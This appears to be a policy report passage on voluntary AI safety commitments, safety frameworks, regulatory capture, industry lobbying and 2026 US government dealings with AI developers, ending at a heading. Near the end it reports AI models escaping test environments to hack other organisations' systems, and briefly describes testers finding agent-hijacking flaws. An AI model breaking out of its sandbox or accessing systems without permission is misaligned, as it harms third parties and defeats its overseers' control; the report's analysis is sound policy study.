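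A company can score highly despite poor conduct. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the points for testing its models before release. But according to Transformer, a whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. They knew about the encryption but had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them.

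Some of these errors raise the scores and others lower them, so adding or subtracting a few points won't correct the average. The scores measure what a company has shown in public, which is still worth knowing. Officials need inspectors, whistleblowers or their own tests to find out what the company actually does.

### Safety frameworks since Seoul

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. By November 2025, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists two signatories, Z.ai of China (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral of France, that still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline.

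It is much harder to tell whether a published framework restrains the developer that wrote it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by vague commitments, which made it hard to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it had kept those commitments. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a release decision.

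Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had substantially carried out their frameworks. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for hiring independent reviewers to check whether a company follows its own framework, and reports that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to do so. Such reviews are limited because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

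Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it said it would announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The following month, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security for model weights had to withstand. In 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic retreated from its earlier commitment to pause. By that summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

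The serious argument for these changes is that a developer that stops alone may only let a careless rival take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But the institute points out that this depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Nobody has said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

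The argument may justify the new policy, but it also shows how little a government could rely on the old promise. Competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2024, and an unconditional promise to stop is useful because it holds under that pressure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to grade the companies, complains in the Future of Life Institute's summary that they now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". That overstates the change, since the revised frameworks still require safeguards, but they do now allow a rival's behaviour to lower the standard.

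The same frameworks have grown in other ways. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions, either new or updated, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and the risks of using models inside the company. California's S.B. 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't require the framework to contain a promise to pause. A developer that expects penalties for breaking its framework has a reason to take out the promises it is least sure of keeping.

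### Late reports and delayed releases

Developers have sometimes released a model first and published the safety report later, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had called the first release experimental, and said it was keeping its commitments. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4, a frontier model, in July and published its safety report in August.

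Google and OpenAI each relied on a word that the promises don't define. If "experimental" models are exempt, a developer can give millions of people access to a model before the promise applies. The delay matters because outside researchers can't check the developer's reasoning until they have the report, and by then any harm may have started.

Developers have, however, held back a few releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released it in August. Waiting was sensible because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Mythos is a stronger example. The model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave up at least some sales by keeping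 it from the public. A developer will evidently hold back a model when its own testers have seen a concrete danger.

Neither case shows that a promise to a government caused the delay. Either company may have delayed to protect its reputation, to avoid lawsuits, or because its staff were worried. Some other restrictions in 2026 weren't voluntary. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*) and opened it to the public on 9 July.

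### Grades from the safety index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety in general, so its index covers more than promises. Seven outside experts look at 37 indicators in six areas and give each company a grade from A to F in each area they assess. They base the grades on public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

| Developer | White House promises kept, on public evidence to end of 2024 | Seoul framework, June 2026 | Index grade, July 2026 |
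|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Signed, none published | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed, none published | F |

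The same companies lead both audits, but their marks are much worse in the index. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had shown that it did roughly what it promised, while the index reviewers asked whether its practices were adequate to the danger. A developer can keep nearly all of a modest set of promises and still get a C for safety, and the safety grade will matter more to anyone worried about catastrophe. In existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, no company got more than a D+. The grades there had been no better six months earlier, when the reviewers found the lack of such plans "jarring", according to Fortune (2025).

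Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's overall grade rose, while the grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. Small changes mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+ by 0.02 points. xAI's drop from a D to an F is larger, but this was also the first time it did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about it.

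The reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It also warns that it has to assume companies' official statements are true, and that it can't assess how well companies protect model weights because they disclose so little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel that thought the danger was small might well have given higher grades, but it would have found the same missing frameworks and loosened promises, since anyone can check those.

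Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That is a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### What the companies would have done anyway

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments can't have caused Anthropic or OpenAI to write their frameworks, though Google DeepMind may have had the summit in mind. For these three companies, governments mostly endorsed what they were already doing.

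The promise is more likely to have influenced companies that published later, such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Many companies published in the same few weeks around the Paris summit, when Wildeford made his count, and that timing is hard to explain without the promise. Of the nine companies in the index, five of the seven that signed in Seoul have published a framework, and neither of the two that didn't sign has. This is weak evidence, since there are only nine companies. The two that didn't sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are both Chinese and work under different rules, and companies that meant to write a framework were probably more willing to sign.

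No one has made even a rough comparison of this kind for most of the White House promises. Wang and colleagues scored the companies at the end of 2024 but not in June 2023, so their 53% includes whatever the companies were already doing. The promises achieved a lot if the average was 20% beforehand, but almost nothing if it was already 50%. Wang and colleagues also scored only signatories, so their scores can't be used to compare signatories with companies outside the agreement.

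A government could have tested whether signing changed the companies' practices by recording those practices on the day each company signed and checking them again a year later. This would have taken little effort compared with getting seven companies to the White House. Officials could run a similar test on the Seoul signatories that still have no framework. If one of them publishes only after a law requires it to, that will be some evidence that its promise had little effect.

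## What interviews and press studies show about industry influence

When a government's agreement with AI developers mostly endorses their existing practices, officials may have judged those practices good enough, or the companies may have persuaded officials not to ask for more. Theories of regulatory capture offer explanations of how companies could do this without bribery.

### How capture works

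The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of industry influence in 1971. He thought that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, often because it keeps competitors out. Suppose a rule moves $100 million from 100 million customers to five companies. Each company gains $20 million, so it can sensibly spend a few million to get the rule. Each customer loses only a dollar, so hardly any of them will spend time fighting it. Officials therefore hear a lot from the companies and almost nothing from the customers.

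The harm from weak AI safety rules is spread even more thinly. Most of it is a small extra risk of disaster for everybody, including people abroad who have no vote.

Later writers described less visible forms of influence. An official who can learn about a model only from its developer will tend to worry about the risks the developer mentions and to measure them as the developer does. Another official may defer to a famous executive because the executive seems to understand the future.

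*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence causing a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them, and neither has a company that benefits from a bad rule it did not influence.

### What the experts said

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, mostly Americans, in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each expert looked at a list of ways industry can influence policy, could add to it, and said which mattered most in AI.

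Most of the experts interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or no rules. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that put duties on the businesses using a general-purpose model but not on its developer. In Laufer and colleagues' economic model, a law of the last kind can make the finished product less safe. Stigler's worry about shutting out competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert thought it irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes it more seriously, arguing that established companies can gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs, and that sincere campaigners may help them by drawing lawmakers' attention to potential harms.

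A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they then avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. The state laws that CSIS studied do require what large companies already do, but legislators may also have picked existing practices because they knew companies could follow them.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
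|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that need computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
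| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Of the forms of industry influence, agenda-setting matters most for negotiations. Some experts worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Wildeford welcomes much the same process, in which company policies become law. Whether this counts as progress or regulatory capture depends on whether the original practices were good enough, which interviews can't show.

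The former staffer also described a congressional hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who knew a lot about cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company. Legislators can separate the two only if they already know the subject well. The staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details for this reason, and compared such arguments to debating the military about its own statistics.

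The numbers in the table are counts of interviews, so they don't measure how well each channel works. Showing the experts a list probably prompted some of their answers, and the interviews left out the people who do the lobbying. The experts also gave 14 goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in more than half the interviews. That makes capture hard to identify, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about whether a policy serves it. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had.

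### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture after ten months of weekly meetings and a review of earlier research. The mechanisms range from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences, exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring existing laws. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and recorded 249 instances. Eleven of the articles contained none.

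Two members of the team read each article separately. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Exact matches are hard to get with 27 labels to choose from, but these readers shared a codebook and still had no label in common for about a third of the articles. Another team could easily arrive at a total well above or below 249.

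The choice of articles also made a large difference. The team drew 25 at random from articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the British, Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. People who study capture naturally share articles about lobbying, and Reuters may rarely mention lobbying because it is so routine, so neither percentage measures how common it is.

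The list is also much broader than the definition used by Wei and colleagues. For example, a company that breaks copyright law has not captured a regulator unless officials change or bend policy to suit it. Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Companies have an interest in making these arguments, but the arguments are sometimes correct, as Wildeford's example of delayed clean energy projects suggests.

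Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their counts whether any of this affected regulation. The list is more useful than the counts because someone investigating a particular negotiation can use it to decide what to look for.

### Money and jobs

Official filings give firmer figures for what companies spend. Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), though it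 also lobbies on matters other than AI. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for those four companies, Alphabet and Microsoft early in 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

More lobbying doesn't always mean more opposition to safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards. Some of that spending may have been self-defence, since the government restricted two of its models in June.

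Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, their executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The centre campaigns for stricter limits on such spending. Many of the donations went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates.

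Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and national rules that pre-empt state laws, while an opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it goes towards elections.

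The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, even though the side opposing him spent less. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to tell what either network's spending achieved.

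In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together and finds that they won every safe race, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

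The money may still have had some influence that election results wouldn't show. A legislator in a safe seat may remember who donated, and a candidate who saw millions of dollars spent to defeat Bores may avoid the subject of AI. But the midterms are poor evidence that AI companies can buy the Congress they want.

The evidence on staff moving between government and industry consists mostly of individual cases. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in the articles they studied: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still owned a stake in a company while in office. Wei and colleagues mention a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The experts disagreed about how serious the problem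 was in early 2024, but several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

### Does influence change the rules?

None of this evidence compares a policy with what officials would have chosen if companies had not tried to influence them. The interviews record what experts believed, the press study what journalists reported, and the filings what companies spent. Spending can create influence, but companies also hire more lobbyists when they face a strict bill, so their spending can be highest when they are losing.

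In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one step in the argument. If companies capture officials by knowing more, they should supply more evidence than anyone else. The researchers analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited, and checked a sample by hand.

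Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments on their own give little sign of information capture.

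That result is useful, but it covers public comments, the most open channel. A company that can get a private meeting has less need to put its best evidence in a public comment. Citation counts are also a poor measure of influence, since an official may pay more attention to one claim from OpenAI than to thirty footnotes from a university. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave the legal argument to them.

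Research on other federal rules comes closer to measuring outcomes, but the results conflict. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention a comment mainly to protect themselves in court. Even when a rule gives a company what it asked for, the agency may not have been captured, because it may have already wanted the same thing.

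### Are private talks easier to capture?

Companies lobby on binding rules as well as voluntary ones, and most of the election money is aimed at legislators. So the risk of capture favors legislation over private talks only if the talks are easier to capture.

There are good reasons to think that voluntary commitments are often more open to industry influence than legislation. A few officials can agree on a commitment with a few companies without any opponents present. There may be no published draft, no vote, and nobody with a right to challenge the result in court. Each company can also refuse to sign, so officials who need a signing ceremony by a certain date have a reason to weaken the text until every company accepts it. A legislature votes in public, usually holds public hearings, and has opposition members who want to find fault.

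Legislation is also vulnerable to influence. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers in most American legislatures, and then a governor or president, so an industry that wants no law needs to block it at only one stage. Campaign donations influence elected politicians more directly than they influence a scientist at CAISI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may write rules that serve the companies they rely on for expertise. Ball adds that AI threatens the livelihoods of teachers, doctors, lawyers and other well-organised professions, so a central regulator might protect those professions instead of the public.

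Captured laws also tend to last longer than captured promises. Officials can replace a weak promise next year, but a weak federal law that pre-empts state laws might stand for decades and prevent states from passing stronger ones. This is a reason to prefer promises when officials know they are poorly placed to resist industry, provided the promises don't become an excuse to delay legislation.

No one appears to have directly compared industry influence on AI legislation with industry influence on voluntary commitments. A researcher would need drafts from both processes, a record of what companies asked for at each stage, and some idea of the other pressures on officials. Legislatures publish most of their drafts, but negotiators of voluntary commitments usually publish only the final text. This secrecy makes it easier for companies to capture the process and harder for outsiders to detect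 it. Complaints about unequal access to the drafting of the EU's code show that a process attached to a binding law can have the same problem. How open the process is and who takes part may matter more than whether the result is voluntary.

### Staff, records and a third seat

Governments can make capture less likely in either kind of process. Winter and Bullock propose hiring technical staff so that officials can check what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues call for more money for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, for the same reason. But Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, points out that companies pay much more than governments. Governments can fill technical posts quickly by borrowing staff from industry, but those people may expect to go back.

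Rules that make officials wait before joining a company they dealt with would reduce that temptation, but they also discourage experts from taking government jobs. Paying officials more might help with both problems. Governments should also care about who pays for their technical staff. Wei and colleagues note that outside organisations, including companies, have funded technical posts in Congress, and one former staffer thought that having more technical experts there made the strictest kinds of regulation less likely. The experts may have spotted real flaws in those proposals or brought the industry's assumptions with them.

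Governments could also publish records of their meetings with developers, showing who attended, what they discussed, and any text that a company proposed. Campaign groups could then answer a company's claims while there was still time to change the decision, and rival companies could point out exemptions written for somebody else. Officials could withhold details of security flaws or unreleased models and still disclose that a meeting took place.

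Publishing records of officials' meetings may do little on its own to limit industry influence. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that 77% of the registered meetings about AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. The register let outsiders see the imbalance but did not correct it. Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough, and some influence happens at dinners that officials would not think to register. Still, transparency is cheap to introduce, and without it nobody can tell whether other remedies are working.

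A more ambitious idea is "tripartism", which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted regulators to cooperate with companies, since a regulator who punishes every slip gets grudging compliance and little information. But a regulator who is flexible about small violations may come to overlook large ones. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations, and the same power to take the company to court, so that the group can act if the regulator ignores a serious violation. A company would then gain little by capturing the regulator unless it also captured the group, and other groups could compete for the seat if the first one became too lenient.

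In frontier AI, someone would have to choose the group, and ControlAI, CeSIA and a civil rights organisation would ask for very different things. Many think tanks take money from the industry, and developers can also fund groups that want stricter rules, as Anthropic has. The group's staff would need security clearances to see some of CAISI's results, and technical knowledge to understand them. Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation can also slow decisions down. One of their experts thought that whoever frames the first draft has the most influence, so the group would probably be most useful before one exists.

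The power to sue is harder to provide. It lets a group enforce a law against a developer when the regulator won't, but there is usually nothing to enforce when the developer only breaks a voluntary commitment. The group can then complain publicly or walk out, which may embarrass the developer, but the developer has much less reason to worry about who holds the third seat than if the group could sue.

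## The US executive's dealings with developers in 2026

In 2026 the White House and the federal departments dealt with AI developers directly, without any public-interest group taking part. A few officials and executives worked out model testing, a military contract, the release of new models and, in September, the Accord. Anthropic took part in all of these dealings. At different times the federal government tested its models, was its customer, opposed it in court and signed an agreement with it.

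### Testing by agreement

CAISI's access agreements are the most routine of these dealings. A developer gives CAISI access to a model, and CAISI's testers attack it and tell the developer what they found. In July 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them, in the right circumstances, to take over the agent's session, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day.

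That was a good result, but it was easy to get because no company wants strangers to hijack its product. Members of Responsible Care were similarly good at preventing accidents in their own plants but kept polluting. If CAISI found a danger that would take six months to fix, the developer would still decide whether to wait.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks when the two disagreed over the terms of use in early 2026. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that the law determines what the armed forces may do and that suppliers should not add their own rules. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for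 fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can piece together from data the government can legally buy.

So the developer was defending a safety restriction and the government wanted it gone, which is the reverse of what the pollution models assume.

Buyers and suppliers who can't agree usually part ways, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could have done so without much harm to either. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the deadline that officials had set for Anthropic, and Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, a small sum next to its commercial sales. But officials had threatened to do more than end the contract. They had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry, or of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain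 risk, a measure meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, applied the label, which threatened to keep Claude out of contractors' military work.

Anthropic responded to the government's measures by suing, whereas the bargaining models predict that a company will make a better offer when its outside option gets worse. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different statute. The models leave out several reasons for a company to hold firm. It may think that a principle is worth losing money over, that giving in would drive away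 staff and customers, or that it will win in court.

OpenAI accepted the "lawful purpose" wording, while saying that its contract also guarded against the same abuses, and got the work. Other developers could draw the uncomfortable lesson that a customer with unusual powers may object if they write safety restrictions into their terms. Federal agencies also differed in how they dealt with the company that the Pentagon called a risk, since CAISI, in the Commerce Department, still had a testing agreement with it.

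### The June order

President Trump's order of 2 June offered developers a voluntary framework for giving the government access to unreleased models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the framework covers the systems that are best at hacking and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Earlier drafts reportedly had longer review periods. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, reportedly warned that a voluntary scheme could become licensing in practice.

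A developer that gives the government the full thirty days may reach its partners a month after a rival that gives none, which is a long delay in this industry. A longer period would give testers more time, but it would also give developers more reason to stay out. A voluntary framework can't solve this problem unless refusing also puts a developer at a disadvantage.

### Nineteen days in June

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June applied export controls to the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. It could cover people inside the country because export controls apply to technology as well as goods, and American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so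 American customers also lost access until 1 July.

OpenAI's next model needed no directive. The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and it did so.

The June order creates no licensing requirement, but a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic will want to know that officials are satisfied before it launches a model. Conner, writing for the legal affairs site Lawfare in October, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in this sense. If Sacks did give his warning, events supported it within two weeks.

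The licensing label may go a little far, since there were only one directive and one request, and a company that ignored the framework would have broken no law. The arrangement also lacks the parts of licensing that protect the applicant. A licensing statute would normally specify which models need a licence, what the developer has to show, how long the agency has to decide, and where to appeal. By October the administration had not published its voluntary framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or what officials would do if a test went badly. Officials have a fair reason to keep the tests secret, especially those on hacking and biological weapons, but that reason doesn't seem to apply to the deadlines and criteria.

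Secrecy also favours companies that already know officials. OpenAI can ask what the government expects before a launch, while a start-up with a surprisingly capable model may not know that it should ask.

### The incidents before the Accord

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. OpenAI's included a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had ignored security concerns that staff raised months before the Hugging Face hack.

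Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that many of the companies at the White House had also called for pacing the development of frontier models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei the most vocal. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, developers can escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to be careful, provided that somebody punishes those who cheat. The US government was well placed to do this because it had export controls and military contracts.

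That morning, President Trump promised not to limit AI or support calls for "guardrails", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and described a race with China that has no second place. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus on legislation was "elusive".

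The companies therefore had little reason to fear that refusing to sign would lead to a federal law. In the pollution models, companies promise little when the threat of legislation is that weak.

### The text of the Accord

The Accord's title can mislead, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and the Accord sets no special rules for systems that surpass humans. He signed an order the same day to replace the older term (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

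The accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then says that companies that train and deploy frontier models should implement four layers of controls and audits. Some coverage made this sound firmer than it is. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the wording, says that the document "mandates" the layers and that companies "must" carry them out.

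The first layer is internal controls. A company should monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developer intends), both during training and after release, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. It should also ensure that its models don't hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways.

Monitoring during training is an improvement on the 2023 White House promise to test models before release. Several of the recent break-ins happened during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. The word "ensure" also sets a high standard, which three of the signatories had recently shown they couldn't yet meet. But the clause contains no threshold and no commitment to stop if a company's controls fail, both of which the Seoul commitments included, at least on paper.

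The second layer is an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Most of the signatories had already promised in 2023 to empower their safety teams, but Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that they had done so. The Accord doesn't specify what power the team should have, such as whether it can delay a launch or only write to the person who decides whether to launch.

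An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is the most valuable part of the Accord, because six companies have now promised an external assessment that California's legislators dropped from S.B. 53.

The audit requirement's weakness is that the company decides what it intends its controls to do and the auditor checks only whether they do it, so a company that intends little can pass. The company also picks the auditor, and presumably pays it. The Accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, and it doesn't define independence. AI auditors don't yet have the equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors apply, nor can they yet lose the right to practise, as accountants can for signing off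 false accounts.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the control teams and the auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find. Directors have powers that auditors lack, such as the power to dismiss a chief executive, but their independence varies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect Meta's board, so he might soon replace a committee that defied him. OpenAI's directors were independent enough to dismiss Sam Altman, but he soon returned as chief executive.

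None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. Under the Accord, they are supposed to give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, but the audit reports go to the board. The Accord calls for less public disclosure than every text that CSIS compared. It also does not explicitly mention the security of model weights.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. These meetings might be useful, if only because government backing should ease the worry about competition law that Ee and O'Brien described. But they would also let six companies, without anyone else taking part, write the standards that a later law may adopt.

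The Accord ends by raising the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories add that they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them. This commitment is firmer than the earlier statements, which use "should," and it makes the Accord a promise rather than a list of recommendations.

### No stated penalty

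The Accord sets no penalty for a company that does nothing. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

American law may offer a weak way to enforce developers' promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so against companies that broke their published privacy policies. A developer that announced an independent audit and never held one might face the same charge. The vaguer promises would be much harder to enforce, since nobody can prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The president's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the FTC.

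Private lawsuits may do more. The plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law through the Hugging Face hack, and argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its models acted on their own. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Plaintiffs in such cases could cite the Accord as evidence of what careful developers do, although Hurwitz and Lu's review suggests a court would treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

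### Who signed and who did not

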